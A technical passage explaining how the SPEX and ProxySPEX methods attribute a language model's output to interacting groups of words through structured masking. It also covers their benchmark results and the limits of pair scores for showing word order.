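A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about eight trillion groups of five, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few groups usually have much influence on a model's output, and that most of these are small. They describe the output for every possible mask as a sum:

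$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} \, F(T)$$

$S$ is the set of words that remain, and $F(T)$ is a coefficient for the group $T$. In the "not good" example, the coefficients are 0.5 for "not", 0 for "good" and −0.5 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −2. If almost all coefficients are close to zero, a small number of runs should be enough to find the rest.

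SPEX finds them in three steps:

1. It runs the model on a structured set of masks, chosen so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins and add up within each bin. Because large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one.
2. It shifts the masks, switching certain words from present to absent and the reverse. The value in a bin changes sign if the shift affects an odd number of words in the group. The pattern of signs over many shifts identifies the group. Kang and colleagues choose the shifts according to an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
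3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave other bins with a single large coefficient, and repeats the search.

The number of runs for $n$ words is about $C \, 2^b \, t \log_2 n$, where $C$ is the number of independent sets of masks, $2^b$ is the number of bins and $t$ is the number of errors the code can correct. With Kang and colleagues' settings ($C = 3$, $b = 8$, $t = 5$), 1,000 words require about 38,000 runs.

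The SPEX paper tested its method on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama 3.2 model of three billion parameters. It measured faithfulness by predicting the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. SPEX was up to about 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score, such as LIME and SHAP. In "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave both "never" and "fails" a positive score, whereas SPEX identified the pair as a double negative. In a text of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked as most important consisted of exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

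*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind SPEX, reduced the computation further. The team noticed that influential interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three words matters, so do most of the pairs inside it. For the groups with the largest coefficients in two tasks, more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by removing one member also had coefficients among the largest.

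ProxySPEX uses this regularity by fitting a simpler model, made of many small decision trees, to the outputs for random masks. Decision trees learn hierarchical interactions easily because each split builds on the previous one. The method then extracts the coefficients from the trees, and about 200 coefficients are enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to get equally faithful results.

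The inputs were 256 to 512 words long for film reviews and a paragraph-reasoning task, and 64 to 128 sentences long for questions about Wikipedia articles. Across four datasets, including one with images, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model with one weight per feature. With few runs, SPEX often did worse than the linear model. SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and ProxySPEX assumes that interactions are hierarchical, so each method can fail if its assumption doesn't hold.

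These gains are evidence that language models combine words in ways that no additive model can reproduce. However, they apply to text from which a random mask has removed about half the words. They are also not evidence that the models use word order. Every remaining word keeps its place, so a nonlinear bag-of-words model could produce the same coefficients.

### Pair scores and word order

A strong pair score doesn't show which rule connects two words. In the language where the first two symbols must match, the methods detected an interaction between these symbols, but a network that required them to differ could produce an equally strong interaction between them. To distinguish the two rules, one has to change the symbols and observe the output. Similarly, a high score for "keys" and "are" would not show whether a model had identified the subject of the verb or merely matched two plural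 forms.

In a sentence without repeated words, one set of pair scores can't show that a model uses word order. Take a nonlinear bag-of-words model that reverses "good" if "not" appears anywhere in the sentence. For "not good", it has the same Shapley scores as the model that reads the words in order, with +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair. The models differ only on "good not", where the pair score is still −2 in the bag-of-words model but 0 in the other.
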